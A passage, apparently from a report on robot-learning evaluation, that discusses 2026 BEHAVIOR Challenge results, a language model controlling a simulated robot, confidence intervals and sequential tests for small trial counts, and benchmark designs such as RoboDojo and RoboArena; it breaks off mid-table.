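IF1001 scored 0.588 on public instances of the 50 tasks from 2025, more than twice the earlier winner's 0.261, so the new tasks do not explain the rise. It scored slightly higher, 0.639, on the 50 new tasks. The robots also had less information than before. The BEHAVIOR Challenge's 2025 rules let entrants use simulator data that identified which object each pixel belonged to, whereas its *Evaluation and Rules* for 2026 allowed only camera images, distances and the robot's readings of its own body.

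The tighter time limit probably hurt slow robots most. With its fastest execution method, IF1001's robot took 211 seconds on average in successful episodes, compared with 313 seconds for people doing the same tasks by teleoperation. The robot's average excludes failed episodes, many of which may have been slow.

IF1001's success rate was similar across three rounds of 1,000 public episodes (39.8%, 41.6% and 41.4%), so luck alone doesn't explain its result. Individual tasks varied much more, and "bringing water" went from five successes in ten to nine. Picking the best result for each instance from all of He and colleagues' past tests raised full success to 79.5%. The rule against picking the best attempts therefore makes a large difference, and several of the contests on real hardware had no such rule and counted the best run.

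### Where the gain came from

The leaderboard describes The North Star's method only as hierarchical recursive self-improvement, in which a system helps to improve itself. The runner-up published much more about what it tried.

IF1001 started from a world action model, which predicts both what the robot's cameras will see next and how the robot should move. A vision-language-action model need only output the movements. The hope is that a model that can predict a cup tipping over will also choose better movements. He and colleagues say their results improved substantially when they switched to it from π0.5, the vision-language-action model behind both leading entries of 2025. The third-placed team in 2026 also used a world action model.

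But the new kind of model explains only part of the gain. Before IF1001 added any specialised parts, its policy scored 0.434 on the public instances. The Robot Learning Collective, which entered again in 2026 with an improved version of its older design, scored 0.392 there with its learned policy alone. The two systems differed in many other ways, so the gap of 0.04 is a rough guide at best. IF1001 then gained much more by adding to its base policy:

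| Version of IF1001's system | Q-score | Full success |
|---|---|---|
| One policy for all 100 tasks | 0.434 | 21.3% |
| With adapters for 17 groups of tasks | 0.494 | 26.9% |
| With the best earlier set-up for each task, plus adapters for four skills | 0.581 | 38.1% |
| Final version, average of three rounds | 0.613 | 40.9% |

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a trained model's behaviour without retraining the whole model. The skill adapters covered picking, placing, opening and closing, and the team trained each one on examples from many tasks. It is unclear how much the adapters helped, because the team introduced them after choosing the best available set-up for every task. The team made that choice using the public instances, which could have inflated the public score. Any inflation seems to have been small, since the system scored 0.615 on the hidden instances.

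IF1001 also trained a separate program to estimate the stage of the task from recent images. A closed microwave looks the same before and after someone heats the popcorn, so a policy that receives only the current image may be unable to determine whether to put the bag in or take it out. Replacing a simple clock with this estimate raised the Q-score only slightly, from 0.480 to 0.494. The gain may have been small partly because the stages were equal slices of time. Larchenko and colleagues compared slices of this kind with the recorded steps of the tasks and found that they matched poorly.

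Some of the progress had more ordinary causes. The Robot Learning Collective raised its score on the 50 older tasks from 0.260 to 0.371, mostly by improving training. The team also found that many human operators had kept moving after they finished a task. The 2025 policy had learned from those final seconds of the recordings and often stopped before reaching the goal, so the team cut them.

### What 200 demonstrations per task leave untested

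Every entrant received 200 human demonstrations of each task in the test. The hidden instances changed the starting state of the objects and the robot's position, but not the task. This is closer to Amazon's 2015 contest, when teams knew every product, than to its 2017 contest. A high score shows that a robot can learn a long household task from many examples, but it is much weaker evidence that the robot can do a task nobody has demonstrated.

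The leading systems are designed around the benchmark's fixed list of tasks. The Robot Learning Collective's policy does not take instructions as input. It uses a separate learned code for each task, so nobody can ask the robot for a 101st task without further training. IF1001's system does take instructions, but the team divided the tasks into groups so that no two in a group start in the same room of the same home, because a policy can confuse tasks that begin with the same view. Seventeen tasks start in one kitchen, so the team used 17 groups. This grouping works well for a fixed list but would be useless to a family that asks for many different things in its only kitchen.

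*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), from another entrant, reports that one shared model scored 0.452 on 50 public tasks, while models specialised by task scored 0.576. With its full set of correcting programs, the system scored 0.641 on all 100 public tasks. The two entries that used these methods scored only 0.498 and 0.495 on hidden instances, according to the leaderboard. The system may have fitted the public instances too closely, or the team may have improved it after the deadline.

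Even a small change from the demonstrations can lower a policy's score. In 2026, seven of the ten public instances of "cook bacon" had the tray on a lower refrigerator shelf, about 41 cm below its position in every demonstration. The Robot Learning Collective's Q-score for the task fell from 0.757 to zero. The shelf was probably not the only reason, because the robot also failed in the other three instances. IF1001 scored between 0.23 and 0.67 on the task in its three rounds, so the change did not prevent every policy from scoring.

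Some evidence also suggests that memorisation does not explain the whole gain. Entrants in both years had the same demonstrations for the 50 older tasks, but the later policies learned much more from them. The Robot Learning Collective's 2026 policy had no examples of recovery in its training data, yet it picked up a beetroot it had dropped and carried on. In another episode, it put a trash bin down too early, then dropped a can straight into it, skipping the usual step of lifting the bin again. Larchenko and colleagues say that in 2025, policies trained on one task made no attempts to recover, and that training on 100 tasks led to more attempts than training on 50. Recovery may therefore depend less on demonstrations of each particular accident than the failures of the 2015 disaster robots suggest.

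So the policies became more flexible within the listed tasks. To find out whether they became more general, the organisers would have to withhold all demonstrations of some tasks until the test, much as HomeRobot withheld its homes.

### A language model at the controls

OpenAI did not train GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, on BEHAVIOR's demonstrations, but the model can study them before a test. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, the model examined each task's demonstrations and prepared a package of notes, reference images and small programs to use in the test. The researchers then froze the package and started a fresh session for the test, in which the model used camera images to choose the robot's next movements.

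A model that nobody had trained to control the robot completed 37% of the 100 tasks within the official step limit, according to He and colleagues. They ran this test themselves, with one instance per task, so the result is too imprecise to rank against IF1001's 41.2%. It is still remarkable given the model's lack of training on this robot, and it is three times the 2025 winner's success rate.

It was also expensive. Preparation and testing together took more than 70 million tokens (the units of text and image data that a language model processes) and over 400 minutes per task. At the researchers' rule of thumb of one dollar per million tokens, the first attempt at a task costs about $70. Later attempts at the same task would cost less because the preparation is already done. Most of the tokens were repeated input, which is cheaper to process.

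The Robot Learning Collective used GPT-6 Astra more selectively, on 14 tasks where the Collective's own learned policy was weak. The model first practised each task in the simulator, where it could save a scene, try a difficult step, check which goal conditions held and start again. In the test it had only the permitted sensors and a few commands for looking and moving. GPT-6 Astra's mean Q-score was 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the learned policy. It scored a perfect 1.0 on installing smoke detectors, a task on which IF1001 never scored above 0.2.

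Results on those 14 tasks overstate the model's general performance, because the team had practised 27 tasks and kept those where the model did better than the learned policy or where the policy scored almost nothing anyway. The comparison shows that the two methods fail on different tasks and that a combination can beat either one, but not how the model would have done on the other 86 tasks. A typical episode under the model's control took 38 minutes and cost tens of dollars, whereas an episode with the learned policy cost about 30 cents. The team's official entry, which included only some of these episodes, finished ninth with a Q-score of 0.446.

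Practice can also replace most of the demonstrations. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), agents received only a series of images from a successful attempt, without the robot's movements. They practised each task for 128 episodes, with another model reviewing the results, and wrote programs to control the robot. On six tasks that most 2025 entrants had failed, the agents reached a mean Q-score of 0.465. This is better evidence of generality than a score based on 200 demonstrations, since a new task would need much less human work. But the method assumes that somebody has already built a simulation of the task, and resetting a real kitchen for 128 practice episodes would be impractical.

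BEHAVIOR also gives slow models extra time, because the simulated home pauses while a model computes. The 2026 rules allow about one second of computing per step, and thirty steps make up one simulated second, so an entry could compute for about thirty seconds per simulated second.

The researchers who reported the 37% result built a virtual apartment without these advantages. GPT-6 Astra got no demonstrations, and time kept running while it worked out what to do. When it tried to fetch bacon for breakfast, it held the refrigerator open with one arm, but the door blocked the other arm from the shelf. It let go of the handle to reach inside, and the door swung shut. In another run, it correctly decided to turn off the burner under an egg, but the egg had charred by the time it did. These were a few selected episodes, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate. They illustrate the need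 for two abilities that BEHAVIOR's scores don't measure: working out how to use an unfamiliar fixture without an example, and acting before the situation changes.

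## How much a few trials can show

UniTeam succeeded in one of three runs at the HomeRobot final, which gives a range of 1% to 91% for its true success rate. The true rate is the share of runs a robot would complete if the test continued indefinitely under the same conditions. Nobody can observe it, but a tester can use a short calculation to find which rates fit the results.

### From a count to a range

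The method is to try every possible true rate and discard those that would make the observed result too unlikely. A robot with a true rate of 0.8% would have a 2.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three runs. Any lower rate would make even one success less likely, so the range starts at 0.8%. At the other end, a robot with a true rate of 90.6% would have a 2.5% chance of succeeding no more than once. The two limits are the solutions of

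1 − (1 − *p*)³ = 0.025  and  (1 − *p*)³ + 3*p*(1 − *p*)² = 0.025

where *p* is the true rate. Statisticians call the result an exact binomial interval, or Clopper–Pearson interval. It is a 95% interval because the two discarded tails add up to 5%. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses it to certify learned policies, because intervals built this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, however small the sample.

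| Result | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 success in 3 | 33% | 1% to 91% |
| 10 in 10 | 100% | 69% to 100% |
| 25 in 50 | 50% | 36% to 64% |
| 23 in 180 | 13% | 8% to 19% |

If a robot succeeds in all ten trials, the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval for its success rate *p* is the solution of *p*¹⁰ = 0.025, or about 69%, so the robot may still fail almost a third of the time. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses Wilson's formula, an approximation that gives a slightly higher limit of 72%. More trials narrow the interval slowly. According to *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, the margin for a policy that succeeds about half the time is roughly 30 percentage points either way after 10 trials and 10 points after 100.

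The last row uses the number of trials in one real-robot round of *RoboDojo*. Those 180 trials cover 18 tasks, so the interval describes average performance on those 18. Predictions about a new task rest on a sample of 18 tasks, which is far less informative than a count of 180 trials suggests.

An interval also allows only for luck, not for changes in the conditions. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes a shirt-folding policy that had succeeded in 13 of 20 trials, for an interval of 41% to 85%. After the lab was reorganised, the policy failed all eight trials from the same starting positions. If its true success rate had still been 65%, this would happen about once in 4,400 such tests.

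The trials must also be independent, and robot trials often aren't. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated benchmark of factory work without resets, each job starts from whatever state the last one left behind. If a robot jams a conveyor and fails that job and the next nine as a result, a tester who counts ten independent failures will be too confident about the failure rate. *HolidayFactory 1.0* therefore recommends treating the whole run as the unit of analysis or modelling the dependence between jobs.

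### How many faultless runs are enough?

If a robot fails with probability *f* in each run, its chance of completing *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *f* gives the highest failure rate still plausible after *n* runs without a failure. For small *f*, the rule of three approximates this rate as 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

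A robot needs 299 faultless runs to support a claim of 99% reliability, and 2,995 to support a claim of 99.9%. At RoboDojo's pace of 67 seconds a trial, those tests would take about five and a half hours and almost 56 hours. If the robot fails once, it needs 473 runs in total to support the 99% claim.

The rule is less accurate for small samples, and it puts the whole 5% in one tail. After ten faultless runs, it sets the upper limit on the failure rate at 30%, compared with 26% from the exact one-sided calculation and 31% from the two-sided interval above. IHMC's thirteen faultless practice runs before the 2015 Finals are consistent with a failure rate of up to 21% by the exact one-sided calculation.

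Whether a 99% success rate is good enough depends on how often the robot works. A household robot that clears the table three times a day would fail about eleven times a year at 99% and about once a year at 99.9%. That difference matters to the family, but a laboratory running 50 trials has almost no chance of detecting it.

### Eight steps in a row

Chances of failure compound over the steps of one task, as they did over the eight tasks of the 2015 Finals. A robot that completes each of eight steps with probability 95% completes the whole task with probability 0.95⁸, or 66%. To reach 90% overall, it must complete each step with probability 0.9^(1/8), or 98.7%, which means cutting the failure rate per step from 5% to 1.3%, almost a factor of four.

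This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that any failure ends the task. If the robot notices each failure and can try again once, with the same 95% chance of success, its success rate per step rises to 99.75% and its overall success rate to 98%. That is one reason error recovery was so valuable to Cartman and UniTeam.

Failures with a common cause also make the calculation too pessimistic. If a badly calibrated camera spoils every step in 5% of runs and nothing else goes wrong, each step succeeds 95% of the time, and so does the whole task. Errors that carry over have the opposite effect. A cup placed too near the edge makes the next step harder, so success rates measured from tidy starting positions overstate how well the robot does when it performs the steps in sequence. *Habilis-β* (2026), which describes a policy built for long continuous operation, reports that some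 policies with high success rates in single trials did much worse when they had to repeat the task without a fresh start.

The average can also hide which step fails. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested one policy on flipping a pancake and serving it. In 23 trials, it picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake every time, but it lifted the pancake off the pan only five times and finished the task four times. Improving the first steps would not have helped it finish more often.

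### Telling two policies apart

Researchers usually want to know whether a new policy is better than an old one, which takes more trials than measuring either alone because both results are uncertain. A standard approximation for the number of trials per policy is

*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true success rates. The constant 7.85 accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist and gives an 80% chance of finding one that does. For a 50% policy and a 60% policy, *n* is about 385. The two together would need 770 trials, or more than 14 hours at RoboDojo's pace. Gao and colleagues give a similar figure, 356 trials per policy, for separating 60% from 70%. Because the gap in the formula is squared, a gap half as large takes about four times as many trials.

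*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) surveyed 13 recent papers on vision-language-action models and found that they typically ran 10 to 20 trials per condition. None reported confidence intervals. So few trials cannot reliably distinguish a policy with a 50% success rate from one with a 60% success rate. With 20 trials each, the 50% policy would outscore the 60% policy about one time in five, and the two would tie about one time in ten.

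Larger differences are easier to establish, but a few trials can still leave them uncertain. In the pancake test, one policy succeeded in 15 of 18 trials and another in 11 of 17, a gap of 19 points. Kress-Gazit and colleagues assumed that every true success rate was equally likely before the trials, and calculated an 11% probability that the second policy was better. With about ten times as many trials at the same success rates, there would have been almost no doubt that the first was better. They therefore ask researchers to report the numbers of successes and trials, because percentages alone don't show how strong the evidence is.

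Testers can compare two policies in fewer trials by starting both from the same layouts. Only layouts where one policy succeeds and the other fails help show which is better. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) estimates that 57 matched pairs can distinguish policies whose success rates differ by 20 points, although the number depends on how often their results disagree. Matching also prevents one policy from looking much better just because it happened to start from easier positions. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two shirt-folding policies from five starting positions, and both always succeeded from three of them and mostly failed from a fourth.

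### Stopping early without cheating

Checking an ordinary significance test after every trial, and stopping at the first positive result, makes a false positive more likely. A tester might do this to avoid running 35 more trials when one policy is clearly winning after 15. Even five evenly spaced checks at the 5% level raise the risk of a false positive to about 14%. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) notes that adding trials to an inconclusive test and running it again has the same problem.

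A sequential test lets the tester check the results after every trial by setting a stricter standard for each check. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues fix the maximum number of trials in advance and spread the permitted 5% risk across them. Their program calculates which combinations of successes justify stopping at each point. They applied it to two versions of a towel-folding policy that had succeeded in 56% and 92% of their 50 trials. With a limit of 50, the test could have stopped after 19 trials per policy.

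A policy called Octo put a carrot on a plate in 68 of 100 trials when distracting objects were rare, and in 59 of 100 when they were more common. The test found no significant difference, but the evidence was too weak to settle the comparison. If the true success rates were 68% and 59%, a confident answer would take about 500 trials in each condition.

Another kind of sequential test resembles a bet. In the version that Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) present in *Beyond Binary Success*, the tester starts with a score of 1 and updates it after each pair of trials:

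new score = old score × [1 + *ξ* × (*r*₁ − *r*₀)]

Here *r*₁ and *r*₀ are the results of the new and old policies, from 0 for failure to 1 for success, and *ξ* is a stake between 0 and 1 that the tester chooses before each pair. If *ξ* is 0.5, the score grows by half whenever the new policy succeeds and the old one fails, and halves when the reverse happens. The tester declares the new policy better if the score reaches 20, which at that stake takes eight wins if there are no losses.

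If the new policy is no better, the tester is betting at fair or unfavourable odds. A gambler who starts such a game with one dollar has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. The risk of a false positive is therefore at most 5%, no matter when the tester stops.

Because *r* can be a fraction, this test also works with partial credit. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues applied it to five long tasks from a Toyota Research Institute study that had used 500 trials on real robots. A sequential test of full success would have needed 376 of those trials, while the new test with partial credit would have needed 286. For cutting an apple, the test of full success could not separate the policies in 50 trials each, but the test with partial credit did so in 29. Part of the saving comes from answering an easier question, though, because the two measures can favour different robots,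 as they can in BEHAVIOR.

### Toyota's blinded study

Those trials came from *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), one of the most careful comparisons of robot policies so far. Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues tested whether a policy benefits from training on many tasks before it learns a particular one. They trained generalist policies, which they call "large behavior models", on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations. They then trained each model further on a single task and compared it with a policy that had learned only that task.

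The study used 1,800 trials on real two-armed robots and more than 47,000 in simulation. Each policy got 50 real trials per task and condition, and usually 200 simulated ones. The operator running a real trial did not know which policy was in control. Every policy ran from each starting layout, in random order, so that a change in lighting would not consistently favour one of them. An overlay on the camera image helped the operator put the objects back in the same places.

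Operators answered yes-or-no questions about each step, and the researchers checked the scoring by having other people review about 27% of the nearly 2,700 trials. The reviewers disagreed about overall success in 2.3% of cases and about individual questions in 6.3%. Such close agreement depends on clear criteria. Kress-Gazit, who worked on both studies, and colleagues recall watching a robot pour ice into a sink and then knock the cup over while putting it down. Two of them called it a failure and a third a success.

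Across tasks, the models with broad prior training did better than the single-task policies and needed three to five times less task-specific data to match them. The evidence was weaker for individual tasks. On five long tasks with real robots, the difference in full success was statistically significant for only two, and the difference in partial credit was significant for four. In simulation, the broadly trained models were significantly better on 3 of 16 familiar tasks under normal conditions and on 10 of 16 when the researchers changed things like the lighting and textures.

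The researchers did not correct for testing so many tasks at once. With 16 tests at the 5% level, chance alone could produce about one false difference on average, so three significant wins out of 16 are only moderately convincing on their own, but ten are very unlikely to be luck.

Two other limits are harder to fix with more trials. The intervals apply only to the networks the team trained, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the team repeated the training. The team also found after the tests that a coding error had wrongly scaled some of the training data. Repeating the real trials would have cost too much, so the team ran a smaller check in simulation. The corrected model performed about the same under normal conditions and better under changed ones, which suggests the error had not created the advantage.

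Even this study could detect only fairly large differences on a single real task. Barreiros and colleagues calculate that with 50 trials the interval is usually 20 to 30 points wide, and they warn that many robotics papers may be measuring noise.

### Two robots, two rankings

More trials cannot settle which robot is better if people disagree about what to measure. Imagine two robots that repeatedly do the same eight-step packing task. Robot A succeeds 60% of the time, and each success takes 20 seconds. When it fails, it fails at the last step. Robot B succeeds 90% of the time, but each success takes 100 seconds, and its failures come at the first step. Each failure takes one minute in total, including the time a person needs to reset the robot.

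| Measure | Robot A | Robot B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full success | 60% | 90% | B |
| Partial credit (average share of steps) | 95% | 90% | A |
| Time per successful attempt | 20 seconds | 100 seconds | A |
| Tasks completed per hour | 60 | 34 | A |
| Interventions per hour | 40 | About 4 | B |
| Average time between interventions | 1.5 minutes | 16 minutes | B |

A packing company that already has a worker beside the robot might choose A, although that worker would have to help every 90 seconds and could do little else. B is clearly better for a family that leaves the robot alone in the kitchen. In this example, a person has to step in after every failure. If a robot can recover by itself, it will go longer between interventions than between failures, and a buyer should ask for both times.

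Time between interventions can also make a robot that does very little look good, because a robot that stands still makes few mistakes that need correcting. *Habilis-β* addresses this by counting an intervention whenever the robot exceeds a time limit, and by also reporting tasks per hour. In an hour of real logistics work, its policy completed 124 tasks, with an average of 137 seconds between interventions. A rival policy, π0.5, completed 19 tasks, with an average of 46 seconds between interventions. The better robot still needed help about 26 times in the hour, which is hard to tell from its 83% success rate.

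Success rates also don't show how long a robot takes. In tests of two-armed robots in *RoboEval* (2025), even the fastest policies took three to ten times as long as people did in the demonstrations. Such a policy looks as good as a quick one under a generous time limit and can look useless under a strict one.

Arkhangelskiy proposes reporting a curve of the share of tasks a robot has finished after each number of seconds. If one robot's curve is higher throughout, that robot is better at any time limit. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on the measure. This happened in tests of four policies that moved objects between bins. One policy, ACT, ranked third by average time, with failures counted as the maximum time. It ranked first by the probability that a randomly chosen attempt would be faster than a randomly chosen attempt by a human operator.

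The curves also contain more information than a count of successes, so they can reveal differences in fewer trials. Arkhangelskiy's test distinguished ACT from each of two rivals with 25 to 30 trials per object, whereas a conventional test for a five-point gap in success would need 600 to 1,500 matched pairs, by the same paper's estimate. But the test detects any difference between two curves, including one where each robot is better at some speeds. Choosing between two such robots still requires deciding how long a customer is willing to wait.

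## Tests of learned policies on real robots

Toyota's researchers used their own robots to compare policies they trained themselves. Comparing policies from many developers is harder, because each developer usually tests in its own laboratory on different tasks. RoboDojo deals with this by running every policy on the same tasks at identical test stations. RoboArena lets laboratories choose any task, as long as they run two policies on it one after the other. Both methods take a lot of robot time, so developers would like to know whether a simulator could produce the same ranking.

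### Identical stations

*RoboDojo*, released in July 2026, has 42 simulated tasks and 18 tasks on real robots, such as stacking bowls, plugging in a charger and packing a backpack. The real-robot tasks are split evenly among three models of two-armed robot.

The station is a white table inside a frame about two metres high. Black curtains keep out daylight, and three fixed LED lamps provide the light. Rigid mounts hold the arms and the head camera in the same relative positions. Before each trial, the operator sees a transparent picture of the required layout over the live camera image and moves the objects until the two match. Five people who tried this took 14 seconds on average to restore a scene with five objects. Three scorers then watch the video of each trial without knowing which policy was running, and developers can appeal against a score.

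The main test uses public layouts, so a developer could tune a policy to them. RoboDojo therefore runs each entry on hidden layouts too, and rejects it if the two success rates differ significantly. Results on the hidden layouts don't count towards the score. On real robots, the check is weak when success rates are low. The organisers would need about 270 trials on each set of layouts to reliably detect a drop from 13% success on public layouts to 6% on hidden ones, but the whole real-robot test has 180. Such a drop would be much easier to detect in the simulated test, which has 2,100 episodes.

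To appear on the verified leaderboard, developers must also release the trained model, code and settings. Other results go on an unofficial list. The release requirement probably does more than the hidden layouts to discourage cheating, because rivals can run the released model on any layout.

RoboChallenge also tests policies on real robots, using a set of 30 tasks called Table30. According to *RoboDojo*, it covers 13 kinds of skill, such as grasping or pouring, and tested five policies at first.

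### What the policies could do

The best of the 30 policies in simulation, Tencent's Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, completed 8.8% of its trials. Expert human operators controlling the same simulated robot through virtual-reality equipment, under the same time limits, completed 76%. These averages give equal weight to five abilities, and no policy was best at all five.

| Ability | Example of a task | Best policy | Expert operators |
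|---|---|---|---|
| Coping with changed scenes | Hang up mugs with new lighting, background and clutter | 9.3% | 87.8% |
| Precision | Put a coin into a slot | 12.0% | 64.0% |
| Long tasks | Sort objects into three baskets | 14.9% | 74.3% |
| Memory | Cover three coloured blocks, then uncover them in a given order | 12.1% | 74.3% |
| New instructions | Complete an equation with the missing number | 1.7% | 79.8% |

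The last row covers held-out tasks, which the BEHAVIOR Challenge does not have. Developers received 100 demonstrations of every other task but none of these, although the demonstrations they received included the necessary movements. The best policy, π0.5, succeeded in about 20 of 1,200 episodes. So the policies had learned to pick things up and put them down, but could rarely do so in a new task.

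Half of the trials in the first row kept the scene used in the demonstrations, and scores dropped even more sharply when the scene changed. On a partial-credit scale from 0 to 100, Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA scored 22 in the familiar scene and 1.6 when the organisers changed the lighting, background, objects and clutter. π0.5 fell from 21 to 5.8. Spatial Forcing, a version of π0.5 with extra training in spatial perception, did best in the changed scene but still scored only 7.0. Testing only in the familiar scene would have ranked Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA first of the three, although it scored lowest in the changed scene.

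Many failures in precise tasks were similar to those teams saw at the 2015 disaster contest. In one task, the robot must pass a card from one hand to the other and push it into a slot. When the handover failed, many policies made the pushing movement anyway. They had learned what usually comes next but did not check that the previous step had worked.

π0.5, the best of ten policies tested on real robots, completed 23 of 180 trials (12.8%). Expert operators completed every task on every robot, so the arms and grippers could do the work. The operators set a demanding standard, since each had more than 1,500 hours of practice and had helped record the demonstrations. An operator standing at the table may also see more than the robot's three cameras capture. But a much less skilled operator would presumably still have beaten 12.8%.

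The average is also a poor guide to performance on any one task. Eleven of π0.5's 23 successes came from two tasks, stacking bowls and standing bottles upright. It failed every attempt at seven of the 18 tasks, including making toast and hanging up mugs.

*RoboDojo* repeated the whole real-robot test three times for three of the policies. The overall success rates were stable, with a standard deviation of at most 1.3 percentage points, but the rates for single tasks varied much more. For putting objects in a safe, π0.5's success rate had a standard deviation of 23.1 points. With ten trials per round, this is possible only if two rounds gave the same result and the third differed by 40 points. The station can keep the lighting and the layout constant, but that doesn't remove the variation that comes from running only ten trials.

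Success rates omit some behaviour, such as unsafe movements. A policy called DM0 moved so erratically that the operators had to watch it closely, ready to stop it. It scored zero, but another policy could nearly hit its operator and still complete the task. In simulation, such movements would at most lower the score.

### Letting the testers choose the task

Stations like these can cover only a small number of tasks, which is an odd way to test a policy meant for all sorts of tasks. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, propose giving up standard tasks altogether. Their idea comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two unnamed language models. It works as follows:

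1. A tester at one of the participating laboratories asks a central server for two policies. The server picks them at random and does not reveal their names.
2. The tester arranges any scene and writes any instruction, such as "put the marker in the mug".
3. The robot attempts the task with one policy and then with the other, from starting positions that match as closely as possible.
4. The tester gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, states which one was better and explains why.
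5. The server adds this preference to all the earlier ones and updates the ranking.

Each laboratory can set up its own scenes, because only the two runs within a comparison need to match. All the laboratories use the DROID platform, a single robot arm on a movable table. Developers run their policies on their own computers and send the commands over the internet, so they can enter without sharing the trained model. For each comparison a laboratory carries out, it earns one comparison of its own policy with another. A specially trained tester tries every new policy first, ready to stop the robot before it damages itself.

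#### From preferences to a ranking

A simple count of wins would be unfair, because some policies happen to face stronger opponents. The Bradley–Terry model corrects for this by giving every policy a strength, here *a* for policy A and *b* for policy B. The probability that a tester prefers A is

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + *e*^(*b* − *a*))

If the strengths are equal, the probability is one half. A computer program finds the strengths that make the recorded preferences most likely.

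Suppose that testers prefer A to B in three of every four comparisons, and B to C in two of every three. The odds are 3 to 1 and 2 to 1, which correspond to gaps in strength of 1.10 and 0.69 (the natural logarithms of 3 and 2). These add up to a gap of 1.79 between A and C, so the model predicts that testers would prefer A to C 86% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two directly.

The prediction fails if C happens to be very good at something A cannot do, like opening drawers. The basic model has only one strength per policy, so it treats such differences as noise. Atreya and colleagues therefore extend it by sorting the comparisons into a few hidden groups of tasks:

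P(A beats B) = Σₜ *ν*ₜ × *s*(*a* + *α*ₜ − *τ*ₜ) × [1 − *s*(*b* + *β*ₜ − *τ*ₜ)]

where *s*(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)), *ν*ₜ is the share of comparisons in group *t*, *τ*ₜ is the difficulty of that group, and *α*ₜ and *β*ₜ record how much better or worse than usual each policy is at it. The term *s*(…) for a policy is roughly its chance of coping with the task, so each part of the sum is the chance that A copes and B does not. The program estimates all of these values from the preferences alone. The formula also allows for tasks that reveal little. If A copes with an easy task 98% of the time and B 95% of the time, only about 7% of comparisons will separate them.

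#### How accurate is the ranking?

Atreya and colleagues tested the method at seven universities, with seven policies and 612 paired comparisons. To check the result, they had the testers also run the other five policies on each task, then calculated a reference ranking from the average progress in all 4,284 runs. The rankings from paired comparisons agreed with this reference better than the ranking from a conventional test, in which each policy had 44 trials on 17 fixed tasks. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking, and the extended model did better than the basic one.

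However, this check favored RoboArena over the conventional test. The reference ranking came from the same scenes, instructions and testers as RoboArena's paired comparisons, and two-sevenths of its runs were the ones the testers had compared. The check therefore measured RoboArena's ranking partly against its own data, but measured the conventional test's ranking against performance on tasks that test had never included. A fairer check would compare both methods' predictions with results from an eighth university. The study does show that a few comparisons per task can substitute for running every policy on every task, which requires far fewer runs.

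Testers often gave two policies the same progress score but still preferred one, for example because it moved faster or more confidently. These preferences are useful because two policies that both put the marker in the mug may not be equally pleasant to live with. However, they make a place near the top partly a matter of taste. A ranking also doesn't show how often any policy succeeds, so the top policy of the seven could still be bad.

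In rankings of this kind, testers can also choose harder tasks as policies improve. This keeps the test useful but makes progress scores hard to compare from year to year, as in RoboCup@Home.

#### Policies with few comparisons

Atreya and colleagues warned that they had not tested how well RoboArena would withstand dishonest testers. In *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, an organiser of the HomeRobot challenge later described a related problem, which was that some teams that volunteered to compare policies often did not finish the comparisons the server assigned them. The leaderboard now marks policies with few comparisons.

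Testers could bias the ranking if they tend to abandon comparisons that are going badly for a policy they favour. Hiding the policies' names should prevent this, but a developer who has watched a policy for months may well recognise it by the way it moves.

Even if every tester is honest, a policy's ranking is unreliable when it is based on only a few comparisons. A policy that wins four out of five against equally strong opponents could have a true win rate anywhere from 28% to 99%. If it wins all five, the basic rating model has no finite estimate of its strength, because a higher value always fits the data better. People most want to know about new policies, which have had the least time to collect comparisons.

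### Changing one thing at a time

At a RoboArena laboratory, the scene, the objects and the instruction all change between comparisons, so a tester cannot tell which of them caused a policy to fail. RoboDojo's changed scenes have the same drawback, and finding the cause of a failure therefore requires a different kind of test.

Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, suggest starting from a task that the policy can do and making a single change. They classify the change by what it affects. It can alter what the cameras see at the start, the wording of the instruction, or the movements that an expert would need to make. These can also occur together, which gives seven combinations:

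| What the change affects | Example, starting from "put carrot on plate" |
|---|---|
| Image | The table has a different colour |
| Instruction | "Put the orange object on the plate" |
| Movement | The carrot is heavier but looks the same |
| Image and movement | The carrot starts in a different place |
| Instruction and movement | "Put carrot in sink" |
| Image and instruction | The plate has a new colour, and the instruction names it |
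| All three | A zucchini replaces the carrot |

Within these combinations, Gao, Belkhale and colleagues distinguish 22 more specific kinds of change, such as camera position, clutter and table height. The list is useful mainly because it shows which kinds a test leaves out. Developers often claim that a policy "generalises" after testing three or four kinds of change, and different developers choose different ones. Even the benchmark that Gao, Belkhale and colleagues built from their list covers only 13 of the 22.

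In more than 1,600 trials on real robots, publicly available vision-language-action models often struggled with changed instructions. This is surprising, given how much text these models have learned from. A model may have learned that carrots are orange and still not connect "the orange object" with the movement it learned for "carrot". RoboDojo's results on new instructions are consistent with this.

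#### What disturbs a policy most

It is much easier to change exactly one thing in a simulator. *RoboLab* tests policies on 120 simulated tabletop tasks. The policies have learned only from demonstrations on real DROID robots, so they cannot have memorised the simulator's scenes during training. In one set of tests, the researchers used two simple tasks with a banana, a bowl and a cube, and varied the conditions:

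| Change | π0.5 | π0-FAST | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
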